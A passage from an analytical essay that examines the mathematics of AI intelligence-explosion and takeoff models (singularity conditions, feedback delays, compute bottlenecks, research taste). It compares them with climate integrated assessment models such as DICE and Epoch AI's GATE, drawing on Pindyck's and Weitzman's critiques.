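The model has a singularity exactly when the sum is finite. For f(A) = kA^p, the sum is finite for every p above 1, however close to 1. A power law therefore cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

Growth can be superexponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. With f(A) = A log A, the growth rate rises as A rises, but the sum diverges, so the solution is a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Ord gives an example in which A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Progress is then proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form two decades earlier because it avoids infinity.

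A worked example shows how much depends on this. Start with A = 1 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is a growth rate g of 15.4 percent a month, and compare three rules for what the growth rate does next:

- exponential: it stays at g
- logarithmic: it rises as g(1 + 0.39 ln A)
- power law: it rises as gA^0.39, which is the equation with the values of Chan and colleagues

The two accelerating rules, the logarithmic and the power law, start with the same growth rate and the same acceleration, 0.39, so the first small gains in A raise both growth rates by the same amount. After 16.65 months, A has grown 13-fold under the exponential rule and 82-fold under the logarithmic rule, and has reached infinity under the power law.

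| Gain in A | Exponential | Logarithmic | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 10-fold | 15 months | 10.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 1,000-fold | 45 months | 22 months | 15.5 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 90 months | 31 months | 16.6 months |

The accelerating curves reach the first tenfold gain within a month of each other. The date when software becomes 1,000 times better depends mostly on whether growth accelerates at all, which moves it by about two years, while the choice between the accelerating curves moves it by about six months. The choice between the logarithm and the power law matters much more for how fast progress gets. The headline figure of Chan and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress, arrives after 15 months on this power law and after 38 months on the logarithmic rule, when A has grown ten-billion-fold.

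If y = 0.39 ln A, the power law multiplies the initial growth rate by e^y, which expands to 1 + y + y²/2 and so on. The logarithmic rule keeps only the first two terms of that series. Adding the third term brings the singularity back, at about 26 months. Whether the model has a singularity thus depends on a term that is negligible at the start, when any measurements would have to be made. Ord concludes more generally that the condition for a singularity depends on f at every level of A, however high, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule one out.

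Even the 16.65-month figure depends on how the doubling time is defined. Li and colleagues, who calibrate the power law in this way, point out that "a doubling time of 4.5 months" is ambiguous when growth accelerates. In the example, it means that software would double in 4.5 months if its initial percentage growth rate stayed constant. Because that rate rises, the first doubling takes 3.94 months. If the phrase means that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues read it, the singularity comes after 19 months. If it means that software's initial rate of increase would add 100 percent of its starting level in 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 11.5 months.

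Ord does not claim that A log A is especially likely. It lies in a narrow zone between the exponential and the power laws, and growth would leave that zone if ideas became even slightly harder to find. His stronger argument against the singularity concerns time.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In a differential equation, each improvement speeds up research the moment it appears. In practice, feedback is delayed because people or AIs must design, train and deploy a better system before it can contribute to the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time.

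The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1, reaches infinity at time 1. If improvement instead arrives in rounds that each add A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which grows extremely fast but is finite after every round. If each round takes a fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so no rule for the size of the improvements can produce a singularity. The same holds if the time per round shrinks towards some minimum above zero.

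A singularity requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. The gains must also add up without limit. Ord proves that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient, so excess on one cannot make up for a shortfall on the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the sum of the times is infinite, and there is no singularity even if A grows astronomically in each round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the sum is finite, and a singularity follows even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined a case that meets both conditions, in which AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and after four years the speed is infinite.

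The question is then how short a round of AI research can get. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered AI that makes each successor quicker to train, but did not suggest this could continue forever. Ord expects rounds to have a minimum length. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades to develop, a better method for the main training run takes months, and a better set of tools around a fixed model can take seconds. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon unless the rest improves too. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. Companies could shorten the loop by continuing to improve a model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far that can go.

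Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the equation with r = 1.386, so that the AI workforce always runs software that is D months old. Any delay above zero removes the singularity. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of about r in every period of length D. With a three-month delay and a workforce that had not been growing before the start, a numerical solution of their equation gives a tenfold gain after 16.65 months, slightly less than the 13-fold gain from plain exponential growth. The workforce's older software slows progress at first, but the gain reaches 1,000-fold after about 33 months and a million-fold only about 11 months later.

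As Ord points out, a short delay therefore removes the infinity without making progress slow. He adds that AI research running at a steady ten times today's speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, with no change in the shape of the curve. The delay does change the likely course of a takeoff. Ord sketches one in which growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates while automation shortens the loop, becomes exponential again at a much higher speed once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off. In that case, a hyperbola could fit the accelerating stretch well and still badly mispredict what comes next.

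Ho and Whitfill make a related criticism of the standard model, Jones's equation, which sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Under the equation, an unlimited number of AI researchers would produce unlimited progress immediately. They object that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation was built for economies where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by factors of ten within a few years.

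### What A measures

The argument so far holds whatever A measures, but the evidence depends on the choice. In the derivation, A is efficiency, the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. Ord notes that the result is strictly an explosion of labour, not directly one of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill make the same point with GPT-2, an old and weak model, infinitely many copies of which would probably achieve little. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a smarter researcher is worth. If the number is very large, r is higher than the estimates. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

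The available estimates of r are based on training efficiency, meaning how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computation it takes to run a model. Chan and colleagues note this mismatch. They also point out that the data come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains credited to better software may be due to the extra chips. That would make the estimates too high for the period the model describes, when the supply of chips is nearly fixed.

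*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. One parameter sets how strongly technological progress increases the research that AI does per unit of computing power, and another sets how strongly it reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one kind limits overall progress. If AI became much more efficient without learning any new tasks, human work would soon limit the research. Under the standard equation, the same efficiency gains alone could cause an explosion, because that equation assumes that no tasks remain for humans.

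The choice of measure can also determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Computer chess has improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is the logarithm of a measure of strength, so the same progress is exponential on the underlying measure. Whether growth counts as superexponential depends on the same choice. A singularity is more robust, because if A becomes infinite then so does its logarithm, but it can still result from the measure alone. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. That average becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 percent, which is an ordinary event, and an AI with an infinite time horizon might still be worse than people at skills that METR does not test. Even if Lifland is right that the horizon must become infinite, that does not imply that progress explodes.

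### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, but the derivation left out the experiments. Including them requires an assumption about how far thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies use σ percent more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually add little because they lack the chips to run experiments.

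Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for an explosion in each case, with the number of chips fixed. The table gives their conditions in the notation used above, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues. The middle row assumes that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research spending.

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion | Outcome with these values |
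|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is larger than β | Met, since 1.40 exceeds 1.01; A becomes infinite |
| σ equal to 1 | Labour's share times λ is larger than β | Not met, since 0.47 is below 1.01; A grows roughly as t^1.8 |
| σ below 1 | β is below zero, so that ideas get easier to find | Not met; A ends up growing roughly in a straight line |

In the last case research effort has an upper limit, because no amount of thinking can substitute for the missing experiments. Software progress can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because humans alone could then have set off an explosion. With the same λ and β, software therefore explodes to infinity, grows roughly quadratically, or grows linearly, depending on a parameter the standard model leaves out.

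Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their baseline version uses labour and raw computing power as the inputs. Chips became much cheaper and companies bought far more of them per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. That value makes the inputs strong substitutes and an explosion plausible.

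In the other version, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still devoted a growing share of their research spending to these experiments, as they would if experiments were indispensable. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both versions use the same observations but define an input differently, and this structural choice reverses the conclusion.

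Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also means that the second regression explains research computing power per employee with a variable that is three times research computing power, so its near-perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) proves little. The baseline estimate is sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the theory doesn't allow an explosion when σ is below 1.

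More efficient software could remove the bottleneck by reducing the compute that experiments need. If both thinking and experiments become twice as productive whenever software does, research effort keeps pace with A, and the condition is again that λ exceeds β. Whitfill and Wu object that the largest models use the same improvements, so a company that can do twice as much with its research chips also trains models that are effectively twice as large, and can run no more experiments at the frontier than before. This assumes that experiments must grow with the frontier. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and get steadily better at extrapolating from them, the bottleneck weakens. Chan and colleagues consider this an open question that needs more data, and Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle it, such as randomly assigning researchers different computing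 budgets and comparing what they discover.

Progress can also speed up greatly when the inputs are complements. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. The figure is very sensitive to σ. If the formula gives labour and computing power equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 4-fold at a σ of 0.67 and about 1,000-fold at 0.91. Forecasters who use the same equation and agree that the inputs are complements can therefore expect almost no change or a burst of progress that is, for practical purposes, like an explosion.

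Ho and Whitfill's calculation covers the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research spending, and they treat their paper counts as a measure of all research effort, including both people and chips. If AI multiplies only the people, r falls to a third of its estimated value. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates then fall below 1, and Chan and colleagues' estimate falls from 1.386 to 0.46. The latter would stay above 1 only if computing power made up less than about 28 percent of spending. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r is lower when only labour grows, but their 17-month calculation leaves out computing power for simplicity and uses the uncorrected figures.

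Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from staff and computing power at OpenAI instead of counting papers. The continuously compounded annual growth rates were about 1.3 for computing power, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Dividing software growth by input growth, with computing power weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, gives an r of about 0.96, before any correction for fixed chips. That is lower than every central estimate from the paper counts. However, this measure leaves out ideas that OpenAI took from outside the company, and including them might raise r.

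Besides experiment chips, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, the computing power for running AI researchers and the computing power for training their successors as inputs that could run short. A shortage of any of these can weaken the effect of better AI on the next round of research.

### Research taste

In its AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project looks to research taste as the possible source of an explosion, because a shortage of experiments limits what faster coding can add. By research taste, it means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The project considers taste more useful to model than the trends Davidson and Houlden mainly rely on, which are trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given performance.

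Better research taste, or judgement, lets a researcher learn more from each experiment, so it still helps when a chip shortage limits the number of experiments. Extra researchers help less in a shortage because they have to share those experiments. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where improvements in taste alone, with no extra chips and no better coding, make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last. Whether this happens depends on how fast taste improves as research accumulates compared with how fast useful ideas get harder to find.

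A simplified version of the AI Futures Model, in the notation above, shows how this changes the threshold. Suppose the number of experiments is fixed and the value of each rises as A^m. Research effort is then proportional to A^m instead of A, and the condition for an explosion becomes mλ > β. With the values of Chan and colleagues, taste has to improve by at least 0.72 percent for every 1 percent improvement in software. If m is 1, the condition is the same as in the standard equation. If m is well below 0.72, progress slows down, and we can't learn this by estimating λ or β from past data, because human researchers produced nearly all of those data and their taste did not improve with every new model.

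With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year and a 43 percent chance within three years. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same step took about a year. Capabilities in the new model also stay finite, because they level off at an assumed limit of intelligence.

Lifland then adjusts these outputs to 30 percent within a year and 60 percent within three to account for what the equations omit. His main reasons are that AI could also speed up chip design and production, and that a company with plenty of AI labour but few chips would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. That switch would change the elasticity of substitution during the takeoff, whereas Whitfill and Wu estimate it as a constant. The three-year figure changes more, rising from 43 to 60 percent, because a longer period leaves more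 time for new chips to arrive.

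## How climate economists chose damage functions, and the criticism they drew

Like the takeoff equations, the damage function in an integrated assessment model (IAM) has to be applied to conditions that nobody has observed. Much of the argument among climate economists has been about its shape.

### How DICE prices a tonne of carbon

The best-known IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy model, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus began developing in the early 1990s. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) lays out the chain of steps that DICE shares with most IAMs.

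A run starts with the world economy. Output multiplied by the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output gives emissions, and a policy can lower them at a cost. DICE then moves the carbon between the atmosphere, the oceans and the biosphere at fixed rates, as Mastrandrea explains in *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy*. The concentration left in the air determines how far the planet eventually warms:

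T = S × log₂(G / 280)

In this formula, T is the warming in degrees Celsius, G is the carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million, and 280 is the preindustrial concentration. S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 2007 version of DICE sets S at 3 degrees, so 560 parts per million leads to 3 degrees of warming and 750 leads to 4.3 degrees.

The damage function converts that warming into a share of output lost, about 4 percent at 4.3 degrees. Most of the loss lies decades or centuries ahead, so DICE discounts it, and a future dollar counts for less than a present one. The discount rate is δ + ηg, where δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With growth of 2 percent, Nordhaus's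 δ of 1.5 percent and η of 2 give a rate of 5.5 percent. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, set δ at almost zero on ethical grounds and η at 1, which gives about 2 percent. A thousand dollars of damage a century from now is worth about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's.

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by running the model a second time with one more tonne of emissions and adding up the discounted differences in damages. Nordhaus's estimate was about $11 a tonne in 2011, while Stern's recommendations implied more than $200.

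### Where the quadratic came from

In 2000 Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated the losses from 2.5 and 6 degrees of warming sector by sector, largely by scaling studies of the United States up or down for other regions. They covered farming, energy and other markets, coasts, health, outdoor recreation, settlements and ecosystems, and made an allowance for abrupt changes such as the shutdown of ocean currents. DICE's damage function was a curve with a linear and a squared term that passed through zero and the two estimates. Those two points fixed both coefficients exactly, so no estimate was left to check whether damages follow a square or some other power.

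By the 2007 version the linear term had in effect disappeared, and the share of output lost at T degrees was

1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman accepted this curve for small warming but not for large. At 12 degrees it gives a loss of only 26 percent. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he cites an estimate that warming of 11 or 12 degrees would expose more than half of today's population, at least once a year, to heat and humidity that kill within about six hours. He proposed a loss of 50 percent at 6 degrees and 99 percent at 12, and added a term to the bracket so that the curve would pass through both points:

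1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The table compares the two curves with a cubic, which Pindyck uses as an alternative to the quadratic. The cubic has a coefficient that makes it match Nordhaus's curve at 2.5 degrees.

| Warming | Nordhaus (quadratic) | Cubic | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 degrees | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 4 degrees | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 6 degrees | 7.9% | 17% | 50% |
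| 12 degrees | 26% | 62% | 99% |

Weitzman wrote that all damage functions are made up, especially for extreme situations, and invited readers to substitute their own guesses. He did not claim that his curve was better founded. His exponent of 6.754 follows from the two losses he picked and has no physical or economic meaning. If he had picked a 90 percent loss at 12 degrees instead of 99 percent, the exponent would have been 3.2 and the loss at 2.5 degrees would have been 6.4 percent, more than four times Nordhaus's figure.

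The curves match closely at low temperatures, but their slopes differ even there, which matters for the social cost of carbon. An extra tonne warms the planet very slightly, so its cost depends on how steeply damages are rising. At 3 degrees, total losses are similar, at 2.1 percent on Nordhaus's curve and 2.9 percent on Weitzman's, but damages are rising by 1.4 percentage points per degree on Nordhaus's curve and by 3.1 on Weitzman's.

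Weitzman tested the consequences in a deliberately simple model. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year for 150 years while greenhouse gases settle at a chosen level, and then the warming arrives all at once and permanently lowers consumption. He drew the climate sensitivity from a distribution with a median of 3 degrees and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5. At 750 parts per million, people would give up practically nothing to avoid climate change altogether under Nordhaus's damage function, but 42 percent of their consumption, now and forever, under Weitzman's, even with a discount rate of 6 percent.

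### An integrated assessment model of AI

In March 2025 Epoch AI published *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and described it as an integrated assessment model. In the model, a planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into better chips and software. Chips and software supply effective compute, which determines the share of work tasks that AI can do. AI's work on these tasks raises output, and the planner invests part of the gain.

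The automation curve, which relates effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do, has the same role in GATE as the damage function has in DICE. The share stays at its present level until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until AI can do every task. If AI can do 10 percent of tasks today and full automation takes 10,000 times the threshold compute, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. Epoch AI sets the starting share so that the model reproduces today's spending on computing. The endpoint is an estimate of how much compute full automation needs, and Epoch AI says it uses a straight line between the two "for tractability".

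In 2013, the MIT economist Pindyck called IAMs close to useless for policy analysis. He extended the argument in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015; journal version 2017). He accuses the modellers of choosing arbitrary inputs, writing damage functions without theory or data, having nothing to say about catastrophe, and creating an illusion of precision. All of these criticisms are relevant to GATE and to the models of AI timelines and takeoff.

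### Arbitrary inputs

Economists can choose a discount rate that supports the climate policy they want, low for a strict policy and high for a lenient one, and then present the output as the model's finding. Pindyck thinks the choice of integrated assessment model hardly matters, because the discount rate more or less determines the social cost of carbon.

How much the discounting inputs matter depends on the shape of the damage function. When Nordhaus ran Weitzman's preference settings through DICE, the discount rate rose only from 5.5 to 6 percent and the results barely changed. In Weitzman's own model, which has a steep damage curve, people would give up about 1 percent of consumption to avoid 750 parts per million under Nordhaus's settings, against 42 percent under Weitzman's. Weitzman assumes no impatience and a higher η, which also measures risk aversion, and risk aversion matters a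 great deal once a near-total loss is possible.

AI forecasting models have inputs that affect their results just as much, such as the growth factor d for timelines and the elasticity of substitution for takeoff. A forecaster who wanted a fast takeoff, or none, could get it with a defensible value of the elasticity, since Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The criticism therefore applies to AI models, and to takeoff models about as strongly as to climate models.

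The parallel should weaken with time, though. Economists cannot measure how much the welfare of people in 2150 ought to count, whereas d and the elasticity are facts about AI development, and experiments like those Ho and Whitfill propose could narrow the estimates. GATE takes both kinds of input. Its users can change the planner's impatience and risk aversion, so an ethical judgement can affect how much the planner invests in AI and therefore when automation arrives.

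Epoch AI's researchers have also faced the temptation that Pindyck describes. GATE's default settings give world economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, consider extremely unlikely. The team had built three optional features that slow growth. One lets AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Potlogea and Ho left all three out of the default settings because they worried that the more bottlenecks they added to slow growth, the more they would be forcing the model towards an outcome they wanted.

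### Equations without theory or data

Economic theory does not determine how output should fall as temperature rises. Pindyck thinks that warming probably slows the growth of output, whereas DICE's function lowers its level. Data do not settle the question either, because studies of weather and harvests cover only short periods and small fluctuations. Pindyck also found the calibration circular. Nordhaus supported his curve by citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had stated that 4 degrees of warming could reduce output by 1 to 5 percent, but the panel had taken that range from a survey of IAMs.

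Pindyck called these damage functions "completely made up". That is a fair description of the exponent, which produces most of the disagreement about damages at 6 degrees of warming, but not of the low end of the curve, where Nordhaus and Boyer at least had sector estimates.

Defenders of IAMs answer that a modeller can attach probability distributions to the uncertain numbers and run the model thousands of times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. Nordhaus did this in 2008, varying the coefficient of the damage function. Pindyck replies that nobody knows the right distributions or even the right equations.

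A quadratic damage function would need a coefficient 11.6 times Nordhaus's to produce the 50 percent loss of output at 6 degrees on Weitzman's curve. Its loss at 2.5 degrees would then be 15 percent, far above any figure from the three main IAMs. A simulation that uses the quadratic and keeps its coefficient within believable limits will never come near Weitzman's curve, however many times it runs.

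This criticism applies to some AI models more than others. METR's time horizons are measured, but the measurements stop well short of the lengths that forecasters need. Jones's equation is supported by theory and by evidence from several industries, though all of that evidence comes from periods of slow growth. GATE's automation curve is the closest to a damage function, because no theory implies that each tenfold increase in compute should automate an equal share of the remaining work, and there is no data on the upper part of the curve. In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub raised a similar doubt about GATE's growth trends, asking how much the conclusions would change if the trends were logistic curves "masquerading as exponential".

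GATE has an option for modeling investor uncertainty, in which the planner considers several automation curves possible. The curves are identical up to some point, after which all but one flatten out, much as Nordhaus's and Weitzman's damage curves start close together and then diverge. Epoch AI assumes that the true curve always continues to full automation, because it wants to study that transition. A user can therefore model investors who wrongly fear a plateau, but not a world in which automation does plateau.

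The AI Futures Model goes further, because its range for d covers curves of different shapes. But that range comes from Lifland's intuitions, so Pindyck's complaint about unknown distributions still applies. In its paper, Epoch AI separates its own model's uncertain parameters from its structural simplifications, and concedes that testing a range of parameter values cannot fully deal with the simplifications.

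### Catastrophe

Modellers choose damage functions that give believable losses for 2 to 4 degrees of warming. Pindyck argues that putting 5 or 7 degrees into them is meaningless, yet the possibility of a catastrophe makes a large social cost of carbon plausible. He reasons that at ordinary discount rates, the most likely outcomes are too mild and too distant to matter much. Weitzman's experiment supports him, since only the steep damage curve made people willing to pay.

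Nordhaus's damage estimates include abrupt changes in the climate, and PAGE, the model Stern used, treats them as a separate source of damage that becomes more likely above an uncertain temperature threshold. However, these figures rest on little evidence, and DICE combines Nordhaus's estimates into one smooth curve. At 12 degrees of warming, its equation gives a 26 percent loss of output, which looks like an ordinary result.

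AI takeoff models deal with extreme outcomes from the start, so they cannot be criticised for ignoring them. Some also fail more obviously. A hyperbolic equation returns infinity, which nobody can take for a forecast, but a curve that bends smoothly towards an assumed ceiling, as in the AI Futures Model, gives no such warning. GATE avoids infinity by leaving out technological progress outside AI, partly because including it would often produce hyperbolic growth and unlimited consumption, which its optimisation method handles badly.

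None of these models estimates harm. The omission matters most for GATE, because it calculates how much the world should invest in AI. For 2025 the result was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The planner in the model gains consumption from automation and loses nothing to accidents or misuse, so GATE is in effect an integrated assessment model with no damage function. That makes it more open to criticism on this point than DICE, which has one. Golub pointed out that AI research also causes harms that its developers do not bear, including loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. Potlogea and Ho take the $25 trillion as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but acknowledge that such harms should count against it.

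### The illusion of precision

Pindyck's last complaint is that a system of many equations that needs a computer to solve looks scientific even when the equations are guesses. His example is the "Limits to Growth" controversy of the 1970s, when computer simulations projected economic collapse as oil, copper and other resources ran out. Like von Foerster's population curve, the models left out the mechanism that mattered, in this case the way rising prices reduce the use of a scarce resource and encourage substitutes. Nordhaus was an early critic of these models, and his 1973 article on the subject had the subtitle "Measurement Without Data". Pindyck does not equate IAMs with them, but he thinks the developers of IAMs have oversold their models.

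AI forecasters have mostly been more careful, and Lifland, Jurkovic and Kokotajlo have all qualified their own models' results. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI states that the model's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts. It also warns that some settings produce optimisation errors, and suggests changing the parameters slightly to check whether a surprising result holds.

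People sometimes repeat the numbers without caveats of this kind. When the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* covered GATE, its introduction led with the figure of 23 percent growth in 2027. GATE is also hard for outsiders to inspect, since it has over forty parameters by Epoch AI's count, and Epoch AI admits that the add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable. Most of these forecasters therefore cannot fairly be accused of overselling, but the worry about what audiences take away is still justified.

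Asking readers to trust the qualitative results and ignore the numbers only partly helps. With all three frictions included, GATE still gives growth of 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and Potlogea and Ho think this should persuade sceptics somewhat. The result does show that these frictions are too weak to prevent a boom. But all of those runs go on to reach full automation, so the result cannot persuade anyone who doubts that AI will get that far.

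### Replies to Pindyck, and his alternative

Pindyck names the economists Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant as people who might find him too harsh, and he lists the arguments for IAMs. Defenders argue that every economic model simplifies, that the climate and the economy affect each other in too many ways to follow without a model, and that an imperfect model is better than none. They also argue that experts who give an opinion have some model in their heads, so they may as well write it down. Nordhaus had conceded before Pindyck's attack that damage functions were a major source of uncertainty in DICE, and Weitzman credits him with not projecting beyond 6 degrees.

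Pindyck accepts IAMs as teaching devices, but for policy he would replace them with a short calculation based on expert opinion, much as Cold War analysts had to reason about nuclear war without data. Experts would agree on a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities. In his example, output 50 years from now falls by 10 percent with probability 0.2, by 30 percent with probability 0.1, and by 50 percent with probability 0.05. Dividing the present value of avoiding those losses by the tonnes of emissions that must be cut gives the social cost of carbon.

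The expected loss in his example is 7.5 percent of output. Suppose the world economy is worth $100 trillion a year and grows by 2 percent, the loss is permanent, and avoiding it requires cutting emissions by 1,000 billion tonnes. A discount rate of 5 percent then gives $56 a tonne, and a rate of 3 percent gives $455. Pindyck admits that the discount rate still matters. The duration of the loss matters too, because if output recovers after ten years, the $56 falls to $14. The main advantage of his method is that its assumptions are easy to see, but someone still has to choose them.

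AI forecasting gives some support to the argument for writing the model down. titotal could critique the April 2025 timelines model in detail because its code was public, which would have been impossible with a bare prediction. Golub makes a similar case for GATE, whose functional forms he values as "a starting point to argue about". Pindyck is right that writing a model down helps only if outsiders can follow it. titotal could do a great deal with one equation for the doubling time, but forty interacting parameters would have been much harder to analyze.

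### Where the two fields differ

Climate sensitivity rests on physics, and AI models have no equivalent basis. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 degrees. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour raise this to 1.2 / (1 − f), where f is their combined strength. An f of 0.6 gives 3 degrees and an f of 0.7 gives 4, so a modest uncertainty in f produces a large uncertainty in warming. Pindyck suspects that scientists may never know f precisely. But they agree on the mechanism and can debate the distribution of one quantity. He contrasts this with the damage function, where they cannot have that debate.

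A feedback loop also drives models of AI takeoff, but no physical law fixes the strength of any part of it. In GATE, Epoch AI uses physics mainly to set a distant upper limit on usable computing. That limit is based on the efficiency that chips could reach and 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives, and is equivalent to nearly seven quadrillion Nvidia H100 chips.

AI forecasters can find out that they are wrong sooner than climate economists can. Nobody can check the damage curves at 4 degrees against actual damage until the world is that warm, and by then the error would be hard to undo. Weitzman cites calculations that about 70 percent of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after emissions stopped, and about 40 percent after a thousand years. GATE's $25 trillion investment figure did not match 2025 when Potlogea and Ho wrote about it that June. They compared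 it with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres, and could not say which missing factor explained most of the gap. Forecasters will be able to check the 23 percent growth figure against national accounts by early 2028.

Quick checks mainly test the early part of a forecast. A timeline model can be right about 2026 and wrong about the curve that follows, just as Nordhaus's and Weitzman's functions can both be right about damages at 2.5 degrees of warming but diverge at higher temperatures. The takeoff equations can be tested directly only once AI has taken over AI research, and if progress then explodes, there may be little time to use the result.

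The two kinds of model also have different users. A government that taxes carbon or counts the benefits of a regulation has to put a dollar value on a tonne of emissions, and leaving the value out amounts to setting it at zero. The argument that economists have no alternative to IAMs is therefore strong in climate policy. It is weaker in AI, where companies, officials and researchers mostly want to know how soon something might happen and how sure anyone can be, and several conflicting forecasts can be more useful to them than one. GATE is the exception because it calculates an optimal level of investment, which is close to a policy recommendation.

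## What uncertain exponents do to averages and tails

People who want a single number from an uncertain model usually take the mean of thousands of simulated runs. This works only if the mean converges as runs are added, and in some models it never does. Weitzman (2009) showed this for the expected loss from warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Li and colleagues found a closely similar result for the expected date of an intelligence explosion.

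### The dismal theorem

Weitzman considers people who consume 1 unit today and C units about two centuries from now, after climate damage. An extra unit in the future is worth C^(−η) to them, where η is the same number as in the discount rate. If η is 2, people who have lost 90 percent of their consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as before. The amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is proportional to the average of C^(−η) over all possible outcomes. Weitzman argues in three steps that this average is infinite.

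1. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, and everyone knows its mean m and standard deviation s. The average is then exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite, because the probability of a very low C falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.
2. In fact nobody knows s. Economists have to infer it from n past observations, so they must give some weight to values of s well above their best estimate. Averaging the normal distributions over all those values produces a Student-t distribution. In the middle it looks almost normal, but its density falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, roughly 1/|ln C|^(n+k), where k stands for the strength of any prior knowledge.
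3. As C approaches zero, C^(−η) grows exponentially in |ln C|. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite.

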